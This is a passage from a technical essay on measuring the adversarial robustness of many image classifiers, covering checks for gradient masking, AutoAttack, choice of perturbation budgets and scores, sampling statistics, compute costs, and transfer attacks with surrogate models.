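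The strongest part of the defence is that most conclusions about groups of models still hold under AutoAttack. In the table, the self-supervised and semi-supervised networks lose their advantage, but the other differences keep their direction. The rank correlation between the two scores across all the models is 0.64, and all statistically significant conclusions from the correlations with other qualities still hold.

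However, checking only the direction of an effect is a lenient test. A1 improves on standard training under both protocols, but the gain is 0.35 under FGSM and PGD and only 0.02 under AutoAttack. The A1 group reaches 90% of the adversarially trained group's score under FGSM and PGD, but 7% under AutoAttack. An engineer who chose an A1 network for its robustness would get almost no robustness. Using a smaller perturbation budget for every model would also spread out scores near zero, without rewarding models on which PGD happens to fail.

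### Checks for a large zoo

A researcher with 300 models can't study each one as thoroughly as someone proposing a defence should, but running the same series of checks on a few hundred images per model is enough to find failures as large as those above. Each check compares two attacks on the same model and the same images, so even small differences are informative.

| Check | What changes | Sign of a failed attack |
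|---|---|---|
| More steps | 100 steps instead of 10 | Robust accuracy keeps falling by several points |
| Restarts | Several random starting points; one success is enough | Every new start breaks more images |
| Second loss | DLR, or cross-entropy with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000 | A large drop, or any clear change after the division |
| Very large budget | ε = 0.5, with the step size raised in proportion | Accuracy levels off above chance |
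| Attack without gradients | Square Attack on the images that survived | It breaks images that the gradient attacks missed |
| AutoAttack | All four parts, on every outlier | The model drops to the level of its relatives |

Adding steps is the easiest change, but a result that stays the same does not show that the attack has found the worst case. If the gradient is exactly zero, the attack gives the same result after 10 steps as after 10,000. Croce and Hein also found that PGD's loss usually stops rising after a few steps, at a level that depends on the step size. One should therefore vary the step size too. In their tests, models on which the largest step size, 2ε, worked best usually had masked gradients.

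Changing the attack's loss tends to lower measured robust accuracy more than improving its step sizes. Over 43 networks, the best ordinary version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Automatic step sizes lowered these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, and changing the step sizes lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. Dividing the logits takes one extra line in the wrapper. In exact arithmetic it doesn't change the model's decisions or its true robustness, so a large drop in measured robustness suggests that the original attack was too weak.

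*Less is more*, which compares shortened versions of AutoAttack on four robust networks, finds that the benefit of random restarts may depend on the architecture. Croce and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of Xiao's network, listed in the earlier table, from 18.50% to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one. Running a few restarts on every model is safer than using one family of models to decide whether restarts are needed.

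At the very large budget, ε = 0.5, the true robust accuracy is known in advance to be at most 0.1%. An attack can turn every image the same grey, as in John and Behmanush's MNIST test. A classifier then gives every image the same label, which is correct for only 50 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Carlini, in *yet another broken defense*, used the same argument on MNIST against a paper that reported more than 60% accuracy at this budget.

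It helps to plot accuracy at several budgets in between. The curve should never rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every image that a smaller one does. A curve that flattens at 20% or 30% suggests that the attack cannot change the model's prediction on some images. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the attack works, because an attack can succeed at a huge budget and still miss adversarial images at 4/255.

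On ordinary networks, Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks. On Engstrom's ImageNet network, it leaves robust accuracy at 46.8%, while targeted DLR leaves it at 27.7%. If Square Attack outperforms the gradient attacks on a model, the gradients are almost certainly at fault. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (ten images in a sample of 5,000) after the gradient attacks have run.

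### Which models count as outliers

A model counts as an outlier here if its score is hard to believe, even if other models score higher. A network without adversarial training is an outlier if it scores near the adversarially trained ones or far above other versions of its own architecture. The A1 networks meet both criteria.

A model's performance on other tests can also suggest that the attack failed. In Hesse and colleagues' tests, the A1 networks keep only 6% of their clean accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, compared with 50% for their standard counterparts and 62% for the adversarially trained group. It would be odd for a network to withstand the worst change that PGD can find at 8/255 and then fail on ordinary blur. A figure as low as 6% is also a reason to check the input pipeline for those images.

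Running AutoAttack on every outlier takes less compute than its length suggests. On an image that withstands every part, it runs up to 100 gradient steps on cross-entropy, 900 on targeted DLR and 900 in FAB, followed by 5,000 trials of Square Attack. But on a standard network without masking, the first part succeeds on nearly all images, so few reach the later parts. *Less is more* reports that shorter sequences often match the full one with much less compute, but that result comes from state-of-the-art robust networks, on which the parts tend to agree. An outlier needs the full sequence because nobody knows yet which part will fail on it.

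If a model is still an outlier under AutoAttack, a closer look at it is justified. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test for this case that checks whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate the model.

### Models that a standard attack cannot test

RobustBench excludes three kinds of network, each of which defeats gradient attacks in a different way. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make the attack harder without making the network much more robust.

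Networks with zero gradients usually round their inputs or internal values. A gradient attack on them returns the original image or a random point near it. One remedy is to replace the rounding with a smooth function that has similar values, but only when computing the gradient. The replacement has to suit each network, so a loop over 300 models cannot supply it automatically.

Networks with random parts can give the same image different labels in two runs, so the definition of robust accuracy has to say how to count such images. An attack can average the gradient over several runs. In the version of AutoAttack for these networks, Croce and Hein average over 20 runs per step and leave out FAB, because its images lie so close to the boundary that a slight random change can undo them. One such defence, by Yang and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 40.8%, but 18.2% under this version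 of AutoAttack. In a general model zoo, the usual source of randomness is dropout that someone forgot to switch off. Classifying the same batch twice and comparing the logits reveals it.

The third kind runs an optimisation loop while it classifies, for instance to clean the image first. The attack would have to compute gradients through every round of the loop, which is impossible or takes a great deal of computation, so these networks need an attack designed for them.

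AutoAttack warns when a model breaks one of these rules, but a model that follows all three can still mask its gradients. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small convolutional network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the combination for about one epoch at a low learning rate. The combined model is differentiable and keeps the classifier's accuracy, but it was unusually resistant to gradient attacks, including AutoAttack's versions of PGD and FAB. Such brief training is unlikely to have made the classifier robust, so gradient masking is the more plausible explanation.

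A model like this would pass the checks that use more steps and probably those that use restarts, and it could reach the top of a ranking based on gradient attacks. Square Attack and the very large budget are more likely to expose it. If their results conflict with those of the gradient attacks and no stronger attack is available, the model should be listed outside the ranking, with its robust accuracy marked as an upper bound that is probably loose.

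## Choosing budgets, scores and the number of images

A budget large enough to separate adversarially trained models usually leaves the other models with accuracies too low to tell apart. At 4/255, the 19 adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues attacked with AutoAttack kept between 30.9% and 62.3% accuracy, whereas AutoAttack pushed nearly all the networks without adversarial training in Hesse and colleagues' collection below 10%. A much smaller budget, probably well under 1/255, would spread out the standard-trained models, but the adversarially trained ones would lose so little accuracy that their ranking would mostly reflect their clean accuracy. Saving an image as an 8-bit file also rounds away changes of less than half a brightness step, so results at budgets that small measure the network's sensitivity, not what an attacker who submits files could do.

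The robustness ranking of a set of models can change with the attack budget, even when the models were all trained the same way. Awad and colleagues trained their 36 networks with the same method and a budget of 2/255, then attacked them with PGD at five budgets.

| ℓ∞ budget | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Model with the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.10 | 72.35 | ViT-Large/16 |
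| 1/255 | 33.98 | 55.18 | EfficientNetB7 |
| 2/255 | 20.17 | 40.84 | EfficientNetB7 |
| 3/255 | 10.88 | 28.13 | ResNetRS101 |
| 4/255 | 5.54 | 19.00 | ResNetRS152 |
| 5/255 | 2.79 | 12.80 | NASNetLarge |

ViT-Large/16 drops from first without an attack to 29th at 5/255, while NASNetLarge rises from 23rd to first. Some leads are tiny. At 4/255, ResNetRS152 is ahead of NASNetLarge by 0.01 percentage points, or five of the 50,000 images.

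### Accuracy as a function of the budget

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy at every budget. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model is already wrong. The robustness curve of a model on N images is

ρ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / N.

It starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this view and gives an example of why two curves can cross. One linear classifier averages many weak features, whose average size η is small. It is highly accurate, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting every feature by 2η. Another classifier uses a single strong feature. It is less accurate but withstands every ℓ∞ budget below 1. The averaging classifier is therefore better at small budgets and worse at larger ones.

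Dong, Fu and colleagues made these curves the main result of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), which compares eight CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet models. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation gives dᵢ directly. For an attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, they run a binary search over ε on each image, as Linsley and colleagues did later. With seven budgets, the search takes only three attacks per image. It assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of the strongest possible attack but not of every actual run, so it is safer to save every adversarial image the search finds and use the smallest perturbation among them.

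Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. A network whose accuracy reaches zero after 100 steps looks more resistant on this curve than one whose accuracy reaches zero after 10. Both have a worst-case accuracy of zero, so the curve measures the attacker's effort.

In their CIFAR-10 example of crossing curves, a network trained with a method called TRADES keeps more accuracy at a budget of 0.05 than one trained with PGD, but less at 0.15. The larger budget is 38 brightness steps, nearly five times the budget either network was trained for, so this crossing has little practical importance. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found several crossings among five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and three single-budget measures ranked the five differently.

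Liu and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against attack budget for 55 ImageNet models, using AutoAttack on 1,000 images, and the curves cross at budgets that people use. For example, a 152-layer ResNet that they trained at 4/255 has a robust accuracy of 46.7% at that budget, while Feature Denoising, an older 152-layer ResNet trained at 16/255, has 41.0%. At 8/255, the older network is ahead. A single test budget therefore favours models that were trained at a similar budget.

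Liu and colleagues also use the budget to explain why one study found transformers more robust than CNNs and another found no difference. This is plausible, but the studies also tested different networks, so the budget may not be the only cause.

Curves do not always change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues trained one small Swin transformer in several ways, all at 4/255, and the curves were so nearly parallel that a single budget would have given the same order. Among their standard-trained models, several of the more accurate ones (Swin, XCiT and T2T) lost accuracy faster as the budget grew, and ViT lost it most slowly. A curve is most useful when the models being compared differ in training method or training budget.

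### The smallest perturbation as a score

Some studies reduce the distances dᵢ to their mean or median instead of plotting them. Both can be read off the curve. The median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve:

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N = ∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε.

This follows because image i adds 1/N to the curve's height at every budget from 0 to dᵢ.

Two networks can have the same mean distance but very different accuracy at a given budget. Suppose network A classifies 80% of the images correctly and an attack needs a change of 3/255 to fool it on each of these, while network B classifies 60% correctly and the attack needs 4/255. If misclassified images count as zero, both means are 2.4/255. At a budget of 2/255, A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 60%, but at 3.5/255, A's is 0% and B's is still 60%. The mean also gives a lot of weight to a few images that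 are hard to attack, since one that needs a change of 40 brightness steps counts as much as 40 that need a change of one. It therefore makes sense to cap distances at the largest budget that still preserves the image's label.

Medians can also rank models differently from robust accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for an iterative version of FGSM, a randomised defence called RSE has a higher median (0.018) than a certified defence called Convex (0.016). At 8/255, however, Convex has 34.3% accuracy and RSE has 23.5%, so their accuracy curves must cross between about 4/255 and 8/255.

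*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) scores models over a range of budgets so that their ranking does not depend on any one budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all ten of its ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking when ε varied. The paper defines the defence frontier as the highest accuracy that any model reaches at each budget, and scores each model by its gap to this frontier over the whole range.

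If that gap is measured as an unweighted area, the frontier contributes the same amount to every model's score, so the models rank as they would by area under the curve. That area is again the mean smallest perturbation, with values capped at the end of the range. This score avoids choosing a single budget, but it weights every budget in the range equally, and someone still has to decide where the range ends. It is convenient for sorting a long list, but the curves should accompany it.

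### Reusing one attack for several budgets

Testing many budgets multiplies the work, so Awad and colleagues ran their slower attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), only at 5/255. As they describe it, they clipped the perturbations from that run for the smaller budgets. MIG takes about seven times as long as 20 steps of PGD. At each step, it averages the gradients from 20 copies of the image at different brightness levels and adds the average to those from earlier steps.

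The algorithm in their appendix does something slightly different. At each of T steps, it computes the averaged gradient at the image for the largest budget and uses it to update a separate image for each budget ε, with a step size of ε/T. All the images therefore move in the same directions, and T steps of ε/T can never exceed ε. Apart from values that reach black or white, the perturbation for budget ε is

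δ(ε) = (ε / (5/255)) · δ(5/255),

so the smaller perturbations are scaled copies of the largest one. If a pixel value moves up in 60% of the steps and down in 40%, it ends one brightness step higher at the largest budget. Clipping to 1/255 would keep that full step, while the algorithm keeps only a fifth of it.

Either version can understate what an attacker could do at a small budget. The gradients come from points up to five brightness steps away, where the best direction may differ from the one near the original. The large perturbation may also push the image toward a class that it reaches only at 5/255, even though another class lies within 1/255. The images are still allowed at the small budget, so the measured accuracy remains a valid upper bound. But the bound may be looser for some models than for others, which can change a ranking.

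Awad and colleagues compared the shortcut with the original attack, MIG, on 640 images and two networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. At small budgets the shortcut was stronger, so using it did not weaken the attack there. But if gradients from the wrong place work better than MIG's own, MIG must be well short of the worst case. PGD was stronger than MIG on most models. At 4/255, ResNet50 kept 20.00% accuracy under MIG and 13.21% under PGD, though the two figures come from different numbers of images.

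Both test networks are CNNs, but seven of the 36 models are vision transformers, so the comparison does not show whether the shortcut works for transformers. In the published MIG results, ViT-Small/16 and ViT-Small/32 have identical scores at all five budgets even though their clean accuracies differ by more than nine points, which looks like a copying error.

PGD is fast enough to run separately at each budget. If it already succeeds on an image at 1/255, there is no need to attack that image again at 2/255. A slow attack can start from a perturbation scaled down from a larger budget, then take a few steps using gradients computed inside the smaller one.

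### Is 8/255 too strong?

Lorenz and colleagues say that detectors easily spot AutoAttack's images, and they blame the usual budget of 8/255. They call it "unrealistically strong" on CIFAR-10 because even human observers nearly always notice the change. Their detector computes an image's Fourier spectrum, which shows how much coarse and fine detail the image contains, and a random forest then labels the image as attacked or clean. With this detector in place, AutoAttack almost always fails, while other attacks succeed more often. They also report that gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as the resolution increases, so CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to larger images.

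A worst-case test checks whether a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, so the attack's images do not need to be hard to detect. A detector that catches AutoAttack's images may still miss other adversarial images within the budget. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that fools both it and the classifier. Any claim that the detector protects the classifier therefore requires testing the two together against such an attacker.

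The objection is still partly right. If a system's operators would notice a change of 8/255, then robustness at 8/255 matters less to them than robustness at 1/255 or 2/255, where the models may rank differently. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to such small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, and they choose the budget to preserve the true label rather than to hide the change. Reporting results at several budgets lets readers use the one that fits the threat they face.

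### Absolute and relative scores

The budget settled, one still has to decide what to divide by. Consider two models at the same budget:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative robustness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 17% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Second | 70% | 15.4% | 0.22 | 78% |

The first model gives more correct answers under attack, but the second keeps a larger share of the correct answers it gave without an attack. Dong and colleagues define attack success rate for untargeted attacks as the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into mistakes. This equals one minus relative robustness, provided that images the model misclassifies without an attack also count as wrong in robust accuracy. The two scores then always rank models in the same order, so reporting both adds no information.

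Absolute robust accuracy is normally the better score for choosing a model to use, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether or not an attack caused it. Relative robustness suits a study of how stable correct predictions are, since it doesn't rise merely because a model classified more images correctly before the attack.

However, relative robustness measures each model on different images. Suppose the first model correctly classifies every image that the second does, plus another 15% that are harder. Those extra images probably lie closer to a class boundary and break more easily. If they all break, the first model's 17% comes entirely from the shared 70%, and its score on those images is 17/70 = 0.24. That is higher than the second model's score, so the order reverses again. The first model stays ahead on the shared images as long as fewer than 1.6 of the extra 15 percentage points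 survive the attack.

Scoring only the images that every model classifies correctly removes this problem but creates others in a large zoo. The shared set can be no larger than the set of images the weakest model classifies correctly. ViT-Tiny/32 in Awad and colleagues' zoo classifies 50.1% of the images correctly, so including it excludes about half of the test set for every model. The remaining images are easy, and scores on them may be unusually high. Adding one poor model also changes every other model's score. It is often better to apply this rule separately to each pair of models whose comparison matters, and to publish absolute accuracy for the whole zoo.

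### Sampling error

If a model's true robust accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on N randomly chosen images will lie within about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N)

of p in 95% of samples. The table gives this margin in percentage points for the sample sizes of several studies.

| Images | Used by | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Awad and colleagues, test of the shortcut | ±3.9 | ±2.3 |
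| 1,000 | Dong and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 1,600 | Awad and colleagues, MIG | ±2.4 | ±1.5 |
| 5,000 | Croce and colleagues | ±1.4 | ±0.8 |
| 50,000 | Awad and colleagues, PGD | ±0.4 | ±0.3 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. In the example above, 17% and 15.4% are only about one standard error apart on 1,000 images, assuming the two results are independent, so arguing over absolute and relative scores would be premature.

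Two models tested on the same images do not give independent results, and this helps. If a sample happens to contain many easy photographs, both scores rise. A paired test ignores all the images on which the models agree and counts only b, the images that the first model alone gets right under attack, and c, those that the second alone gets right. The statistic, from McNemar's test, is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

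and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The two most robust networks in Liu and colleagues' comparison are a large Swin transformer, at 62.3%, and a large ConvNeXt, at 60.1%. On 1,000 images, the difference is 22 images. If only one of the networks is right on 100 images, Swin on 61 and ConvNeXt on 39, then z = 22/√100 = 2.2 and the difference is significant. If only one is right on 200, then z = 22/√200 = 1.6 and it is not. This number can't be calculated from the two accuracies, so a comparison should publish whether each model classified each image correctly under attack. For 300 models and 5,000 images, that takes 1.5 million bits per budget, or less than 200 kilobytes.

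### Many models, many pairs

Hesse and colleagues' set of 326 models contains 326 × 325 / 2 = 52,975 pairs. If all the models were equally robust, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 2,650 false significant differences. Because each model takes part in 325 tests, these false findings cluster, and one model with a lucky sample can appear to beat dozens of others. The clustering does not change the expected number of false findings.

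The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 52,975 pairs, |z| must exceed about 4.9 instead of 1.96. If two models disagree on 500 of 5,000 images, the smallest significant difference rises from 0.9 to 2.2 points. On 1,000 images with the same rate of disagreement, it is 4.9 points. The milder Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences, which is usually enough for an exploratory comparison. A researcher who planned only a few comparisons in advance should correct for just those.

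A ranking is more informative if it gives each model a range of places. A bootstrap can estimate these ranges by drawing 5,000 images with replacement from the 5,000 in the test, ranking all the models again on this sample, and repeating this a few thousand times. If a model lands between 4th and 19th place in 95% of the samples, the table should report that range. The bootstrap needs no new attacks, but it accounts only for the choice of images, not for the dependence between related models.

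The top score in a large comparison also tends to overstate that model's true robustness, because among equally robust models, the one whose strengths happen to match the sampled images ranks first. Retesting the leading models on images not used to select them removes this bias.

### Random seeds and computing time

Attacks also add randomness, but with AutoAttack this matters very little on ordinary robust models. Croce and colleagues repeated their test with four random seeds on four networks.

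| Dataset and norm | Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over seeds (points) | Time on one V100 graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82 | 0.016 | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80 | 0.000 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84 | 0.018 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 25.31 | 0.010 | 1.6 hours |

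On ImageNet, a standard deviation of 0.010 points across seeds is half an image out of 5,000, while the sampling margin at this accuracy is ±1.2 points. Computing time is therefore better used on more images than on more seeds. This applies to AutoAttack on networks it handles well, but results from a short PGD run or a network with masked gradients can vary much more from one seed to the next.

At these running times, 300 copies of the robust ResNet-18 would take 480 hours. This is only a rough estimate for a whole zoo, because real zoos contain larger networks and mostly less robust ones. Less robust networks take less time because AutoAttack spends most of its running time on images that survive. If a gradient step takes three times as much computation as a plain prediction, an image that survives every part of the attack takes about 35 times as much as one that is misclassified in the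 first part.

Suppose 270 of 300 models are standard-trained and misclassify almost every image after the first part of the attack, while the other 30 are robust and keep 45% accuracy. Suppose also that the average network needs five times as much computation per image as ResNet-18. On 5,000 images, each standard model then takes about 0.7 hours and each robust one about 14. The total is around 600 hours on one V100, or three days on eight, and the 30 robust models account for more than two-thirds of it. Using 1,000 images would cut the total to about 120 hours on one V100.

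AutoAttack is fast on standard models only at budgets where it distinguishes them poorly, so the estimate rises at the small budgets where they differ. If a standard model still classifies 45% of the images correctly under attack at some small budget, attacking it takes as long as attacking a robust model at 4/255. Measuring that one point on the curve for all 270 models would take nearly 3,800 hours.

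Scionis and colleagues avoid this by combining several attacks that search for the smallest perturbation and keeping the smallest one found for each image. One run gives the whole curve, and the user fixes the number of queries (forward and backward passes through the network) in advance. Under the ℓ2 norm, their combination with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models not used to design it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it did so on up to 10.

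When there are many models to compare, a practical approach is to plot each model's accuracy against the attack budget on 1,000 images, then run AutoAttack at one or two chosen budgets on 5,000 other images for the models whose ranking matters. At 14 hours per model, running AutoAttack on the top 20 would take 280 hours.

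## Reusing one set of adversarial images on all models

A white-box comparison repeats the attack on every model. A transfer attack runs once, on the surrogate, and every target then classifies the same saved images. If a gradient step takes three times as much computation as a prediction, running ten steps of PGD on each of 300 models takes as much computation as classifying the test set 9,000 times. The transfer version is equivalent to classifying it 330 times, 30 for the attack and 300 for the targets. It also works on targets without usable gradients, such as 8-bit networks, and other laboratories can download the images and test their own models on them.

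The drawback is that a target can do well in this test either because it is robust or simply because it differs from the surrogate.

### How similarity enters the score

Let m_t be the target's margin, the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and m_s the surrogate's. Suppose the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers m_s. If the target is roughly linear over so small a distance, its own margin falls by

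ε · a · ‖∇m_t‖₁,

where ‖∇m_t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The number a measures how well the two gradients agree: it is the share of that sum on pixels where their signs match, minus the share where they differ. The target therefore keeps its correct answer if

m_t(x) / ‖∇m_t‖₁ > a · ε.

The left side is the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that would fool the target, so it depends only on the target. The agreement a is 1 in a white-box attack and near 0 when the gradients are unrelated. At a budget of 8/255, an attack with a = 0.1 is only as strong as a white-box attack with a budget of 0.8/255, so it fails against a target that a change of 1/255 could fool. If a is 0.5, the attack is as strong as a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255, which is enough to fool a target three times as robust.

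Transfer accuracy, the share of the surrogate's adversarial images that a target classifies correctly, is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a very loose one. How loose it is can be measured with TA-Bench, a benchmark of ten timm networks from *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Each network serves as both surrogate and target, on 5,000 images that all ten classify correctly.

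Adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 surrogate with 100 steps of iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) at 8/255 left the other nine networks with an average accuracy of 87.79%. A stronger attack, which adds momentum and randomly alters the input at each step, lowered that average to 35.70% with the same surrogate, targets and budget. A white-box attack with this budget would reduce the accuracy of most such networks to almost zero.

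The choice of surrogate also affects how the targets rank. The table shows the eight targets that Li and colleagues attacked with each of two surrogates, ResNet-50 and ViT-B. For these results, they combined the stronger attack with a method that changes how gradients flow through skip connections.

| Target | Type | Accuracy, ResNet-50 surrogate | Place | Accuracy, ViT-B surrogate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
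| Swin-B | Transformer | 47.66% | 1 | 23.26% | 7 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 47.64% | 2 | 28.76% | 4 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | Neither | 38.70% | 3 | 25.92% | 6 |
| BEiT-B | Transformer | 36.82% | 4 | 15.60% | 8 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | CNN | 29.42% | 5 | 37.24% | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 28.52% | 6 | 33.66% | 3 |
| Inception v3 | CNN | 7.92% | 7 | 36.40% | 2 |
| VGG-19 | CNN | 2.72% | 8 | 28.32% | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.48. Someone who used only ResNet-50 would conclude that transformers are more robust than CNNs, while someone who used only ViT-B would lean toward the opposite conclusion.

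Evaluations of transfer attacks have the same problem in reverse, since an attack can look strong because its surrogates suit the targets. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine several surrogates, calls earlier evaluations systematically biased, partly because they ignored how the choice of surrogates affects transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers and also warns of widespread problems that can make comparisons unfair.

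### Preprocessing between the saved file and the target

In a white-box attack on the network's input, the perturbation reaches the network unchanged. A saved adversarial image, however, may first go through the target's resizing and cropping. Li and colleagues found that several earlier studies had fed adversarial images straight into the targets or only resized them to the right input size.

They measured the effect with the I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50. The targets' average accuracy was 86.16% without their own preprocessing and 87.79% with it, so the share of images that fooled a target fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, or by about an eighth. For individual models, they published only a bar chart without printed values. The average could hide a large effect on one model. If the whole gain came from one of the nine targets, that target's accuracy would have risen by nearly 15 points.

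Li and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker perturbations. Part of it could also come from the image format, because a network makes more errors on images in an unfamiliar format even without an attack. Classifying the unattacked images through both pipelines would separate the two effects.

They recommend giving each target its official preprocessing, which for ResNet-50 means resizing the adversarial image to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation and taking the central 224 by 224 pixels. The surrogate should resize the image to its default input size without cropping. The attacker doesn't know how a target will crop, so the perturbation should cover any region the target might keep. For the same reason, the attacker shouldn't save images after a central crop.

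### What resizing by one pixel does

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found much larger effects in an earlier experiment, reported in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. They resized 500 images to 330 pixels a side, attacked them, and then enlarged the adversarial images to 331 pixels. In a second test, they instead added one row and one column of black pixels, which moved the picture by a pixel. The table shows the accuracy of Inception-v3 before and after each change. The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest perturbation by repeatedly treating the network as linear.

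| Attack | Resizing by one pixel | Padding by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 30.8% → 56.2% | 36.4% → 39.6% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 36.4% → 51.0% | 34.5% → 38.8% |
| DeepFool | 2.6% → 99.4% | 0.9% → 97.2% |
| C&W | 2.6% → 97.8% | 0.8% → 70.2% |

Interpolation explains part of this. When bilinear interpolation enlarges a row of 330 pixels to 331, each new pixel is a weighted average of two old neighbours. At the left edge nearly all the weight is on one of them, and in the middle of the row each gets half. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the picture hardly changes. But if the attacker raised one pixel by 4 brightness steps and lowered the next by 4, the two changes cancel in the middle of the row. For perturbations with independent random signs, the perturbation's root-mean-square size over the whole image falls by a third. Real perturbations aren't random,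 so this is only a rough guide.

Padding involves no interpolation but still undid almost all of DeepFool's effect, so averaging can't be the only cause. A perturbation also has to line up with the grid on which the network applies its filters, and moving the image by one pixel disturbs that alignment. DeepFool and C&W are weakened most because they stop just past the decision boundary, which also makes them sensitive to rounding. FGSM uses its full perturbation budget on every image, which leaves it more margin.

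This also helps reconcile the two experiments. The I-FGSM images in TA-Bench used a fixed budget of 8/255, and those that fooled a different network had already remained adversarial under a much bigger change than a resize.

The network is still vulnerable to white-box attacks, because an attacker who knows the resizing step can compute the gradient through it, as Fort did. When Xie and colleagues placed a fixed border of black pixels around the input and attacked Inception-v3 through it, accuracy was 1.1% under both DeepFool and C&W.

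Their actual defence chose the size and position at random from 12,528 combinations each time it classified an image. Its accuracy was 96.9% on C&W images made without taking the defence into account. When the attacker instead looked for images that worked on 21 of the combinations at once, the same defence's accuracy fell to 62.9%.

In 2017, random resizing and padding looked like a promising defence. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it came second among 107 teams in a competition at the NIPS conference. Two years later, Xie and several of the same colleagues used it to make an attack transfer better to other models.

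Attackers without access to the network can adapt too. *Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022) describes attacks that identify common preprocessing steps, often from a few hundred queries, and then account for them. Even the least efficient of these outperformed every attack that ignored the preprocessing. If an unusual input size protects a model from adversarial images made for another model, that protection therefore should not count as robustness.

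### Adversarially trained surrogates

An adversarially trained surrogate can reverse the comparison between standard-trained and adversarially trained targets. Awad and colleagues used MIG at 16/255 to make adversarial images on standard-trained and adversarially trained copies of four small models (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16). The targets were standard-trained and adversarially trained copies of eight larger architectures, and the test set had 2,000 images, two per class.

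| Surrogates | Average accuracy of standard-trained targets | Average accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard-trained | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The adversarially trained targets score 15 points higher than the standard-trained targets when the surrogates are standard-trained, but 13 points lower when the surrogates are adversarially trained. The ranking still reverses after dividing by clean accuracy. With standard-trained surrogates, the adversarially trained targets keep 75% of their clean accuracy and the standard-trained targets keep 42%. With adversarially trained surrogates, they keep 20% and 34%, respectively.

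Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks learn. In their example, an adversarially trained network bases its prediction on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while a standard-trained one relies more on feather texture and background. Perturbations of features that many networks share should transfer widely. However, their 36 adversarially trained networks also share a training budget and largely the same procedure, while the standard-trained ones were downloaded and had been trained with various recipes. Some of the strong transfer between adversarially trained models may come from this shared training setup.

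TA-Bench provides a partial check, because its three adversarially trained targets come from other research groups. At 8/255 and with the stronger attack, images made on a standard ResNet-50 left these targets with 94.17% accuracy on average, and images made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 left them with 86.37%. The adversarially trained surrogate again lowered accuracy more, but the gap was much smaller. Both figures are far above white-box results. Under white-box attack at 8/255, a comparable network, Singh and colleagues' large ConvNeXt, kept only 40% of its correct answers.

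Against the standard-trained targets in TA-Bench, the better surrogate depended on the attack. With I-FGSM, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was far more effective, leaving the targets with 47.49% accuracy, compared with 87.79% for the other surrogate. With the stronger attack it was less effective, leaving 43.00% compared with 35.70%, so it is premature to say that adversarially trained models are always better surrogates.

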